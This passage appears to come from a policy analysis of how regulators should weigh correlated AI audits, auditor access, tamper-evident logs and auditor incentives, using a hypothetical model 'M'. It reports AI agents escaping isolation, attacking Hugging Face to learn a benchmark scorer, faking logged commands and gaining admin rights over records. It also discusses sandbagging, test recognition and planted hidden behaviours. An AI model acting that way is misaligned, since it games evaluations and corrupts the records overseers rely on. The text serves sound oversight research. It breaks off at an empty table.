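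A small difference of this kind matters much more when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail, and a program fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs. Taking a majority vote among five programs cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 100, but it would cut it by a factor of more than 100,000 if failures were independent. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, whereas five would be enough under independence. Eckhardt and Lee invented these figures because almost no data existed at the time.

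Suppose half of dangerous systems are easy to detect and half are hard, and an auditor misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, or 20% overall. Even if three auditors had nothing in common, about 2.2% of dangerous systems would get past all three, rather than the 0.8% we get by multiplying their overall miss rates. Three clean audits would then leave M at 0.11%. Almost all the dangerous systems still undetected would be hard ones, so a fourth audit would miss about 35% of them rather than 20%.

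The same objection applies to the audit of an unrelated kind that brought M to 0.098%. That figure assumes the audit catches 80% of the systems that the other three missed, and those systems may be harder than average for any method to catch. If it missed 30% of them instead of 20%, M would be 0.15%. A regulator should therefore ask how well a new kind of audit works on dangers that the old kind missed, not how well it works in general.

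Eckhardt and Lee's theory is about programmers chosen at random, but they note that two particular programs might fail on entirely different inputs, which is better than independence. A regulator can choose auditors that fail on different systems in the same way. If two auditors each missed ten of the 50 dangerous systems but never the same ones, two clean results would rule out danger.

The theory also affects how a regulator should combine the audits. In the model, a system fails when most of its programs fail, and if more than half of programmers would get an input wrong, adding programs makes the vote more likely to be wrong on that input. Suppose that 60% of auditors would miss a danger. A majority of a three-auditor panel would miss it 65% of the time, but all three would miss it only 22% of the time. M's regulator should therefore require every audit to be clean, or explain any that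 is not, and should never clear a system by majority vote.

Hard cases create a floor on the miss probability only if some dangerous systems would get past every auditor of the kind, as they do in the common-cause model. If the hardest systems get past most auditors but not all, enough audits will eventually catch them. The table compares the common-cause model with one in which difficulty varies smoothly. Both models give exactly the same miss probabilities for one audit and for two. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare the same two kinds of model with different figures.

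| Clean audits of one kind | M, if misses are unrelated | M, if difficulty varies smoothly | M, under the common-cause model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.21% | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.36% | 0.49% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 0.21% | 0.48% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 0.098% | 0.48% |

Ten clean audits would clear M if difficulty varies smoothly, but a thousand would not under the common-cause model. Comparing auditors two at a time cannot show which model is right, because the models' predictions differ only for groups of three or more auditors.

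### Where the 0.46 comes from

Nobody has measured beta for audits of AI systems. Ghanem and Al-Bander derived a value of 0.46 from Kohli's nine AI judges. The nine judges had an effective number of two, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 between them. Ghanem and Al-Bander then found the values of g and q that would produce that correlation among auditors who each miss 10% of dangers. The value of g was 4.6%, which is 46% of the misses.

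M's auditors miss 20%, and at that rate the same correlation gives a beta of 0.49. This small change reverses the result, because three clean audits and a fourth of an unrelated kind would then leave M at 0.105%, just above the threshold.

Taiko Toeda, who replicated the study, showed that 0.46 is only an upper bound, because the same correlation is compatible with any floor from zero to 4.6%. The common-cause model gives the highest floor because it assumes that the auditors overlap only on dangers that all of them are certain to miss.

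In Kohli's data, the judges were wrong on about 32% of the items. Given their measured correlation, the common-cause model predicts that all nine would be wrong together on at least 16%, but they were all wrong on only 5.1%. The floor is therefore at most about a third of what the model implies, and beta is at most about 0.16. Some of that 5.1% may also reflect doubtful answer keys. With a beta of 0.16, three clean audits would leave M at 0.19%, and no number of them would bring it below about 0.17%. That is much lower than 0.48% but still too high.

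Several of Ghanem and Al-Bander's headline results depend on numbers they chose. They calculate how often an audit would find and report a fault that an AI agent had missed. They set beta at 0.90 for an AI auditor built on the same model as the agent, and at 0.05 for a combination of different companies' models and a fixed, rule-based checker. They also assume that an internal audit team reports 60% of what it finds and that an outside firm paid by the company reports 90%.

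On these assumptions, an internal team that uses the agent's own model finds and reports only 5.9% of the faults that it could in principle see. Other plausible values give 2.0% to 15.7%. For the kind of fault each audit handles worst, an outside firm that uses the agent's own model catches 8.9%, while an internal team with different tools and tamper-proof records catches 51.6%. Under a more cautious assumption about those tools, the internal team catches 30.6%, which is still better but by much less. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting such figures as detection rates for real systems. The figures also leave out whatever the human auditors would find by themselves.

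One of their results does not depend on the chosen values of beta. If a company can rewrite its logs without leaving a trace, an auditor who relies on those logs cannot detect the change, however good the auditor's other methods are.

M's regulator should therefore work with a range for beta. In *A robust Bayesian approach*, analysts similarly set lower and upper limits for each uncertain quantity and see how much the answer changes. If beta is 5%, three clean audits leave M at 0.09% and it passes. If beta is 46%, they leave it at 0.49% and it clearly fails. Since both results fall within the range, the regulator should hold M back until its developer or auditors have shown that the overlap is small.

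### When a second argument lowers confidence

The calculations so far treat each audit as a test that either finds the danger or misses it. But a safety case often combines different kinds of argument, such as a test result and a proof. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) analyses an argument with two such "legs". The claim is that a protection system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One leg is a run of 4,602 tests without a failure, and the other is a formal verification that the program meets its specification.

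The testing leg depends on a correct oracle (the method of deciding whether an output is right), and the verification leg depends on a correct specification. An engineer who misunderstood what the system should do may get both wrong, so the two assumptions may fail together.

In one of their examples, the tests and the verification each left 12% doubt about the claim, and together they left 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4%. In another example, the oracle and the specification were each 80% likely to be correct, but the probability that both were wrong was 10%, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent. The tests alone left 7.4% doubt, and adding the verification reduced it only to 6.2%.

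Adding a second leg of evidence can lower confidence. In an example from Littlewood and Wright, confidence was 80% at the start, 96.6% after verification alone and 99.96% after 10,006 clean tests alone, but 96.7% after both. Only about 1% of systems in this example are perfect, so a system seldom passes verification against a correct specification, but it always passes against a wrong one. Passing therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. If the specification is wrong, the oracle used to judge the tests probably is too, which makes the clean tests weak evidence.

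They found this case by a numerical search and doubted that real experts would hold such beliefs, which include being nearly certain beforehand that the specification is correct. Something similar could still happen with M. Suppose there is a 5% chance that M recognises the auditors' tests. Suppose also that a model that recognises them always gets a perfect score, while one that doesn't gets a perfect score one time in ten, because most models make small mistakes. A perfect score then raises the chance that M recognises the tests from 5% to about 34%, which weakens the evidence from every other clean audit that used those tests. An auditor should therefore find out how often ordinary safe models get perfect scores before treating one as evidence of safety.

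Littlewood and Wright also proved that clean tests can never reduce confidence in a claim that a system is perfect, since a perfect system always passes. The equivalent claim for M is that it entirely lacks a dangerous ability. A model without the ability would never show it in a test, so a clean capability test cannot reduce confidence in that claim, though it may add very little if M could be underperforming on purpose.

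### Measuring the overlap

No report will mention a danger that every auditor misses, so the most direct way to count such misses is to plant dangers and see how many of them no auditor finds.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country, and does not admit to it when asked. The researchers used the models to compare tools for an AI investigator, but a regulator could also use them to measure how much its auditors' findings overlap.

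Suppose three auditors all missed the same five of the 56 planted models. The true share of dangers that escape all three could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 20%. Three clean audits clear M only if that share is below about 1.9%, so even 3% would be too high. More auditors might catch some of the five, but a small experiment can show that these three miss too many of the same dangers. Ruling that out takes a larger experiment. To be 95% confident that the share is below 1.9%, the regulator would need about 160 planted models, each caught by at least one auditor. The models should also have many different behaviours, because 56 models that share 14 behaviours provide less evidence than 56 unrelated ones.

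The result also depends on how the behaviour was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour, and that stronger training against confession made auditing harder still. If the planted dangers were easier to find than real ones, the experiment would understate the miss probability and perhaps the overlap. A regulator should plant dangers in several ways and use the worst result.

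A regulator could also test a suspected cause of shared audit failures by removing it. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) does this in a simulation of AI reviewers, switching a shared cause on and off and comparing how often the panel as a whole fails. The simulation fixes in advance the chance that the cause misleads each reviewer, so it cannot show how often real auditors would be misled. But a regulator could have the same auditors examine two sets of planted models, one with a shared library of scenarios and the other with scenarios they had written separately. The two sets should contain different models so that auditors don't remember the answers.

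Comparing what auditors find in M itself takes less work. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers use the same method, capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected a program. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam et al., 2001) explains that such an estimate can help managers decide whether to stop inspecting.

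Suppose one red team finds 40 ways past M's filters, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the ways past the filters, there are 30 / 0.6, or 50, in total. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four remain.

This reasoning fails if the teams tend to find the same flaws. Suppose M's filters have 100 flaws, each team finds 80 of them, and the teams' misses overlap as in the common-cause model with a beta of 0.46. Both teams would find about 70 of the same flaws, and the method would estimate a total of about 91. Together the teams would have found about 90, so the regulator would conclude that roughly one flaw remained, when about ten did.

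Studies of software inspection found the same bias. According to *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the underestimates were substantial. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) drops the assumption that inspectors work independently. A regulator using such a model for M would still need enough auditors to estimate the overlap, and could first test the model on planted flaws.

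The bias can also go the other way. If one team attacks M's biological safeguards and another its protections against hacking, their lists will have nothing in common, and the estimated number of remaining flaws will be unlimited. The regulator should therefore compare only teams that searched for the same things. If their lists barely overlap, many flaws probably remain and the regulator should hold M back. If the lists are nearly identical, either few flaws remain or the teams searched in the same places, and the regulator would need a team with a different method to find out which.

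## Deciding how much access, time and computing power auditors need

A second team can examine M by a different method only if M's developer gives the team what the method requires. An auditor who can only send M questions cannot study its internal activity, and three days is too short to design and run a new kind of test. The value of a clean audit therefore depends on what the developer let the auditor see, for how long, and with how much computing power.

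### Five kinds of access

With the simplest form of access, auditors ask questions and read the answers, as any customer does. Brundage and colleagues want even the least thorough audit to include several versions of the model and the ability to switch off the filters. An auditor can then find dangerous abilities that the model shows when asked, but can't easily tell whether it failed a test because it lacks an ability or because it held back. Developers worry even about this much access. Researchers have used it to infer a model's characteristics, recover its training data and train copies on its replies, as Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

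The next kind of access is to word probabilities. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next word and choosing one. Suppose M has a one-in-10,000 chance of starting its reply with a particular harmful sentence. An auditor who sees only answers needs about 30,000 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing that sentence at least once. An auditor who can look up the probability of each word in the sentence can multiply them to get the one-in-10,000 figure directly. But a competitor can also learn more from each reply if it comes with these probabilities.

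Internal activations are the numbers passed between a model's layers as it produces a reply. An auditor can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise the pattern that accompanies lying or suspicion of being tested. Activations also reveal part of a model's design, which developers guard closely. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from METR, the nonprofit evaluator to which it gives the most access.

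An auditor who has the weights can retrain M to remove its safeguards and see how dangerous a thief could make it. An auditor can also search the training data for examples that would have taught M a hidden behaviour, such as a response to one secret phrase, which no realistic number of questions would reveal. But if the weights leaked, the developer would lose the whole product. Training data can contain personal information, and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing some material.

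Access to staff and records lets auditors check things that testing M cannot reveal, such as whether the company followed its own release procedure or runs a riskier model internally. The developer fears that this access will leak its plans and cause legal trouble.

These fears are reasonable, but they justify controlling access more than refusing it. Companies already show their books to accountants and possible buyers. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from those industries, such as having auditors work on the developer's premises, giving them monitored laptops, or letting only one member of the team see a particular secret. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets each side keep its secrets from the other, though only on small systems that no customer uses.

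### Can more data replace access?

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor with less access to a model could compensate by asking more questions or using more computing power. In three experiments, they trained probes to do an auditor's job, varying how much of the model each probe could see, how many questions it could use and how large the probe was. They ran every combination 64 times.

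In the first experiment, the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes between the two groups' average predictions. Each classifier turned five numbers into a yes-or-no prediction. Raising the number of questions from 4 to 100 cut the error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1, as long as the probe was fairly large. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and seeing inside the classifier cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap is the difference between the model's average answers for the two groups, and the auditor can see those answers from outside.

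In the second experiment, which used 1,500 classifiers, the developer sometimes cheated. The auditor asked a classifier about one case, and the developer reported either the true answer or the answer to a similar case with the opposite result. Goyal and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, however many questions they used. Access to the classifier's confidence raised the average score by 0.08, the layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, for an average of about 0.7. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it still carries traces of the question. Using more than about 100 questions per classifier made little difference, and larger probes rarely helped.

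The third experiment is the most relevant to M, because the auditor had to tell whether a language model was lying. Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Each model had classified statements as true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had those instructions and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

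The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. An auditor who can't see inside a model can therefore nearly match one who has a single layer and 100 transcripts by collecting thirty times as many transcripts, but each one needs a label saying whether it is a lie. For M, getting those labels could be harder than getting access to the layer.

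These scores are for the kind of lie Goyal and colleagues trained the probes on. When they tried other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew an answer, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. On one kind, where a model under pressure chose an answer it would not normally give, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data usually made the results on new kinds of lies slightly worse, probably because the probes learned details specific to the lies they were trained on.

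The difference would matter a great deal for M. Suppose that a dangerous M would lie when asked whether it had held back on a biology test, and that a safe M would tell the truth. An auditor asks once and checks the reply with a probe that wrongly flags 10% of honest replies. If the probe's ratings of lies and of honest replies both follow bell curves of the same width, a score of 0.98 means the probe misses about 5% of lies, and a clean result lowers M's probability of harm from 5% to 0.3%. A score of 0.67 means it misses about 75%, and a clean result lowers the probability only to 4.2%. An auditor who reports the 0.98 score when M tells the kind of lie on which the probe scores 0.67 would overstate the evidence by a factor of about 14.

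Small classifiers can help a regulator decide what kind of access an auditor needs. If the answers already contain what the auditor needs, as when measuring the gap between two groups, asking more questions is enough. The auditor needs deeper access to the system if the developer could swap the answers. Small classifiers cannot show how many questions M requires, because M's long replies carry far more information than yes-or-no answers.

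Open models are much closer to M, but they vary. Probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. A rule based on Gemma that text is enough would be too lax for Mistral's model and might be too lax for M. These models also lied mainly because someone told them to, and a frontier model that lied for its own reasons might give different signs. The charts that Goyal and colleagues published also slightly overstate the probes' performance, because they show the best of 64 runs, picked on the same data used for scoring. A regulator could still use open models for rehearsals. It could require an auditor to show, before testing M for lying, that its probe catches several kinds of lie that were not in its training data.

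### Auditing games

An auditor of M wouldn't know in advance what to look for. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a secret and other teams try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran an early one in 2025. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with access to the weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, but a team that could only question the model did not.

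One game can't show whether the weights, the training data or the team's skill made the difference. Later work such as AuditBench, which has 56 models with planted behaviors, is larger and easier to repeat. The advantage of deep access may also be smaller in other tasks. Goyal and colleagues cite a comparison in which lie detectors with access to a model's internals did only slightly better than those without it.

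A regulator could use planted models to measure how much access helps auditors before it argues with a developer about access. It would let some teams examine the models' internals and others only question the models, then compare the share of planted dangers each group missed. Suppose the first group missed 20% and the second 50%. If misses were independent, the regulator would need three clean audits of M with internal access or six without. A developer that refused to share M's activations could then choose to pay for the extra audits. But if teams without internal access always missed a certain kind of danger, extra audits by such teams would not help, and the developer would have to give auditors internal access.

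### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion. They stress that their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time | Access | Example of what the auditor could claim | What could still escape | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Questions to several versions, word probabilities, written reasoning, filters on or off, a few documents | In three weeks we found no sign that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to bring out; hidden systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
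| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals, samples of logs and training data, computing records, past incidents, interviews across departments | We repeated the company's own tests, and it followed its release procedure | Trouble in whatever the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All internals and training data, any system or employee, continuous monitoring | The company has trained nothing above an agreed size in secret | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
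| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs everywhere, unannounced inspections, several separate teams | The company is keeping to its limits even if it is trying to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they recommended the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the third might become feasible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if companies and governments soon invested heavily in the methods.

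At the first level, auditors take most of what the company says on trust. That would catch a carelessly built M, but not one that was underperforming on purpose. At the second level, auditors use internal access to check for deliberate underperformance and to confirm that the model they tested is the one on sale. M's regulator should want at least the second level, because the extra cost is trivial compared with M's expected harm of $5 billion.

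Time is a bigger difficulty, because a developer may replace a version before a six-month audit of it is finished. Auditors can reduce this problem by studying the company's security, logs and release procedure before M exists, which leaves only the tests of M itself for the weeks before release.

The levels describe effort, and none of them comes with a miss probability. A regulator can't assume that a level 2 audit misses 20% of dangerous systems, or that a level 3 audit misses 5%. It could measure the miss probability at the lower levels by giving auditors planted models and the access and time each level allows. That would be harder at level 3, where most of the work concerns a company and its staff, because a dishonest company can't easily be created as a test case.

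### How long real auditors got, and what they saw

The most closely documented audit of 2026 followed a breach. In July, OpenAI was running agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices, and METR published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

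The table compares that investigation with other recent work by METR and with government testing before release. The dates for the government tests come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model compiled that list from published reports, and a person spot-checked it. The staffing information for METR's study of the pace of Anthropic's research comes from a blog, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

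| Audit | People and time | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, July and August 2026 | Three people, six days over three visits | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, talks with nine researchers | Seven agreed questions; no queries to the main model; OpenAI could redact |
| Misbehaving agents inside four companies, February and March 2026 | METR, one month | The companies' most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning | The companies could redact |
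| One section of Anthropic's August risk report | Three METR authors | The internal version of the report | Nothing beyond the report; Anthropic could veto publication |
| Pace of Anthropic's research, August to October 2026 | About two and a half full-time staff, 11 weeks | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |
| METR's standing team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people, ongoing | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No customer data, legally privileged material or architecture |
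| AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | Three working days | A version from before release | Time |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | One week | A version from before release | Time |

All of these were voluntary, and the developer could have said no.

The government institutes had the least time for testing. Under the EU's Code of Practice, 20 business days is appropriate for testing most systemic risks. The British institute had less than a sixth of that for Opus 4.6 and eight days for the previous model, Opus 4.5. The longest recent testing period on miclchen's list is METR's for GPT-5 in 2025. METR got a first version four weeks before release and worked for three weeks.

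The breach investigation shows how extra days can help auditors. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, and at that stage the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then invited the team back twice, and for the third visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. Until then, the team had thought a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages referred to a phase of the project, but it was an agent's name. If the team had stopped after two days, it would have based its conclusions on less than a quarter of the transcripts it eventually received.

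The probes of Goyal and colleagues were tiny, with at most 200,000 parameters, but auditors need computing power to run the model and to read what it wrote. In six days the breach team used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, which also raised the team's limit from 40 million tokens (pieces of words) a minute to 400 million. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens each, one person would need about 180 years of full-time work to read them once, while a model could read them in about 16 minutes at the higher limit.

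The team therefore left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Those agents made mistakes that the team didn't notice for some time, and METR expects that others remain. Some of the agents on the message board had also been running Sol, so the team was partly relying on one of the models it was investigating. In a case like this, a regulator should ask for at least one reader from another company.

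Computing power is no longer a serious limit for simple questions. Counting alone would clear M after about four million trials without a failure. If each trial used 2,000 tokens, an auditor with the lower limit of 40 million tokens a minute could run them all in under three and a half hours. But people still need days to design a useful test. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected new experiments to take significant time.

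The breach team could not query the internal model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away. The seven questions covered what the agents did and why, but not whether the breach belonged to a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. A regulator deciding on M would need the answers to those last three questions most. OpenAI had good reason to lock the model away, but it could have let the team test a copy with no network connection.

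Government testers sometimes get better access. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 assessments by May, and developers sometimes gave it versions with weaker safeguards so it could see what the model itself would do.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight because they had only that report to work from. Other METR staff saw much more when they reviewed the same report's section on AI systems that speed up AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agree with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but they find it plausible that its models had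 already crossed an early warning threshold. An auditor with only the company's report would have found it hard to dispute the company on that point.

Readers of a public audit report can't check much of the evidence for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. A regulator deciding on clearance can avoid this problem fairly simply, because a developer's fear of competitors is a reason to keep evidence from the public but not from a regulator that can keep it confidential. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to company boards and, in some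 cases, regulators.

Since October, Anthropic has been developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. The third adds access like an employee's, which only METR has so far. In the upper two tiers, Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, and evaluators can publicly object to them. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does. That is the right aim, but a company that chooses its auditors can also choose which of them get more access.

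### Protecting records against alteration

Deep access is of little use if the developer can change the records before the auditor arrives. Ghanem and Al-Bander showed that no method can detect a change that leaves no trace, so the developer has to keep its records in a form that makes changes detectable.

Engineers can do this with fingerprints. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. Suppose M's developer sends the regulator the newest fingerprint every evening. If the developer later rewrites an entry from March, that entry's fingerprint changes, and so does every one after it, so the log no longer matches the regulator's copies. The regulator must hold these copies because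 a developer with the only copy could recalculate the whole chain. The fingerprints reveal nothing about what the entries contain, so the developer can send them without disclosing trade secrets.

But the chain protects an entry only after it is written, and the entry may be false from the start. During the Hugging Face breach, some agents found a way to make the log show a different command from the one they ran. METR found faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the agents' message board for the investigation, other agents had obtained administrator rights over the computers that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages but could not rule it out. Since a model can threaten the record as well as its developer can, M's log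 should come from a separate machine that M cannot reach and that records what actually ran.

A log can also be incomplete. The breach team tested for this by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. An auditor can check a developer's logs the same way, if the sample comes from a source the developer doesn't control, such as customers' copies of their conversations with M. A developer that had deleted 1% of its records would pass a check of 100 items 37% of the time, but a check of 300 only 5%.

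Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting to find whole systems that a developer has kept out of its logs. A developer with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its logs account for 98% of them, about 1.4 million are unaccounted for. That is probably too few to train a new frontier model, but more than enough to retrain M without its safeguards. The auditor could then ask how the developer used those hours. The method is technically hard, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower levels to take the company's figures on trust. They also recommend protected channels and rewards for employees who report hidden systems.

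Sometimes a company will refuse to hand over its records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to respond as accountants do, by drawing an adverse inference if the company has no adequate reason. If M's developer withheld the log of its safety tests without such a reason, the auditor would assume that the log contained unfavorable results and would not issue a clean finding.

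## Choosing auditors who can report a bad result

An auditor who refuses to issue a clean finding may lose the client. Deep access and months of work are of little use if the auditor finds a danger in M and then softens the report or says nothing about it. So the regulator also has to ask who chose the auditor, who pays, and what the auditor would lose by reporting a bad result.

### How a developer gets a lenient audit

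The crudest way to bias an auditor is to make its fee depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues warn that banning such fees is not enough, because an auditor may still expect future work or continued access to depend on favourable findings. That expectation can bias even an honest auditor. Suppose a red team gets M to give half of a dangerous answer. The team has to decide whether to call this a danger or a minor limitation, and if it hopes for next year's contract, it may sincerely choose the second.

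A developer that picks its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Suppose five firms can test M. If M is dangerous, four of them would each find and report the danger 80% of the time, and the fifth would never report it. If the developer chooses the fifth firm, a clean result leaves the probability that M is dangerous at 5%. If the regulator draws the firm at random, one clean audit lowers that probability to about 1.9%.

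A developer can shop for a clean report even among honest auditors if it can hide unfavorable ones. If M is dangerous and five honest firms examine it separately, each with a 20% chance of missing the danger, there is a 67% chance that at least one report is clean. A regulator that saw only the clean report would estimate a 1% chance that M is dangerous, when the correct figure is about 3.4%.

Refusing payment does not remove the pressure on auditors to stay on good terms with companies. METR is funded by donations and, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it depends on companies for access and computing credits. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with companies affected which redactions it contested, and that METR sometimes refrained from making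 an unflattering claim. Auditors who are less open about this presumably feel the same pressure.

### Paying pollution auditors to be accurate

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. But auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, when a proper audit cost around 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings.

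*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement, run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers left 240 of 473 plants under the old system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

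Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but repeat readings put the figure at 59%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from hiring better firms. This also counts against a theory, cited by Duflo and colleagues, that auditors are psychologically unable to stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client.

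Gujarat's auditors hid about two-thirds of the violations under the old system and about one in seven under the new one. As a rough illustration, suppose M's auditors find 80% of dangers but hide them at these rates. M would then need 13 clean audits at the old rate and four at the new one, compared with three if the auditors hid nothing. Even these counts are too low if the auditors all want the same developer's business, because they would tend to hide the same dangers.

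The plants responded to the more accurate reports by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, which Duflo and colleagues put at 28% in a later summary. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits the regulator's habit of reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015.

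The experiment tested four changes together, so it cannot show which mattered. The reported readings jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but no randomly chosen group went without them. Applying the method to AI is harder because nobody has an instrument that measures how dangerous M is. A regulator could instead repeat a fifth of each auditor's tests and pay bonuses for finding dangers it had planted in other models. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal of this kind, in which whoever pays the agent secretly changes something and checks whether the agent reports it.

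### Breast implants that the certifier never tested

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants across Europe on the basis of a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German firm that PIP had chosen and paid. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV visited PIP's premises eight times, always with advance notice. It never had the implants tested and never looked at PIP's business records. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been using industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women had received its implants.

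PIP deceived its certifier, TÜV, whose legal duties were limited. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, although they had to act on signs that something was wrong. An honest auditor could have followed those rules and still missed the fraud.

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires certifiers to make a surprise visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines, partly because there were too few certifiers to handle applications under the stricter rules. For M, the equivalent of a surprise visit is to test the version customers use, from an ordinary account the developer cannot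 recognise as the auditor's.

### Five ways to appoint an auditor

| Arrangement | Gain | Cost | Supply of qualified people | New weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
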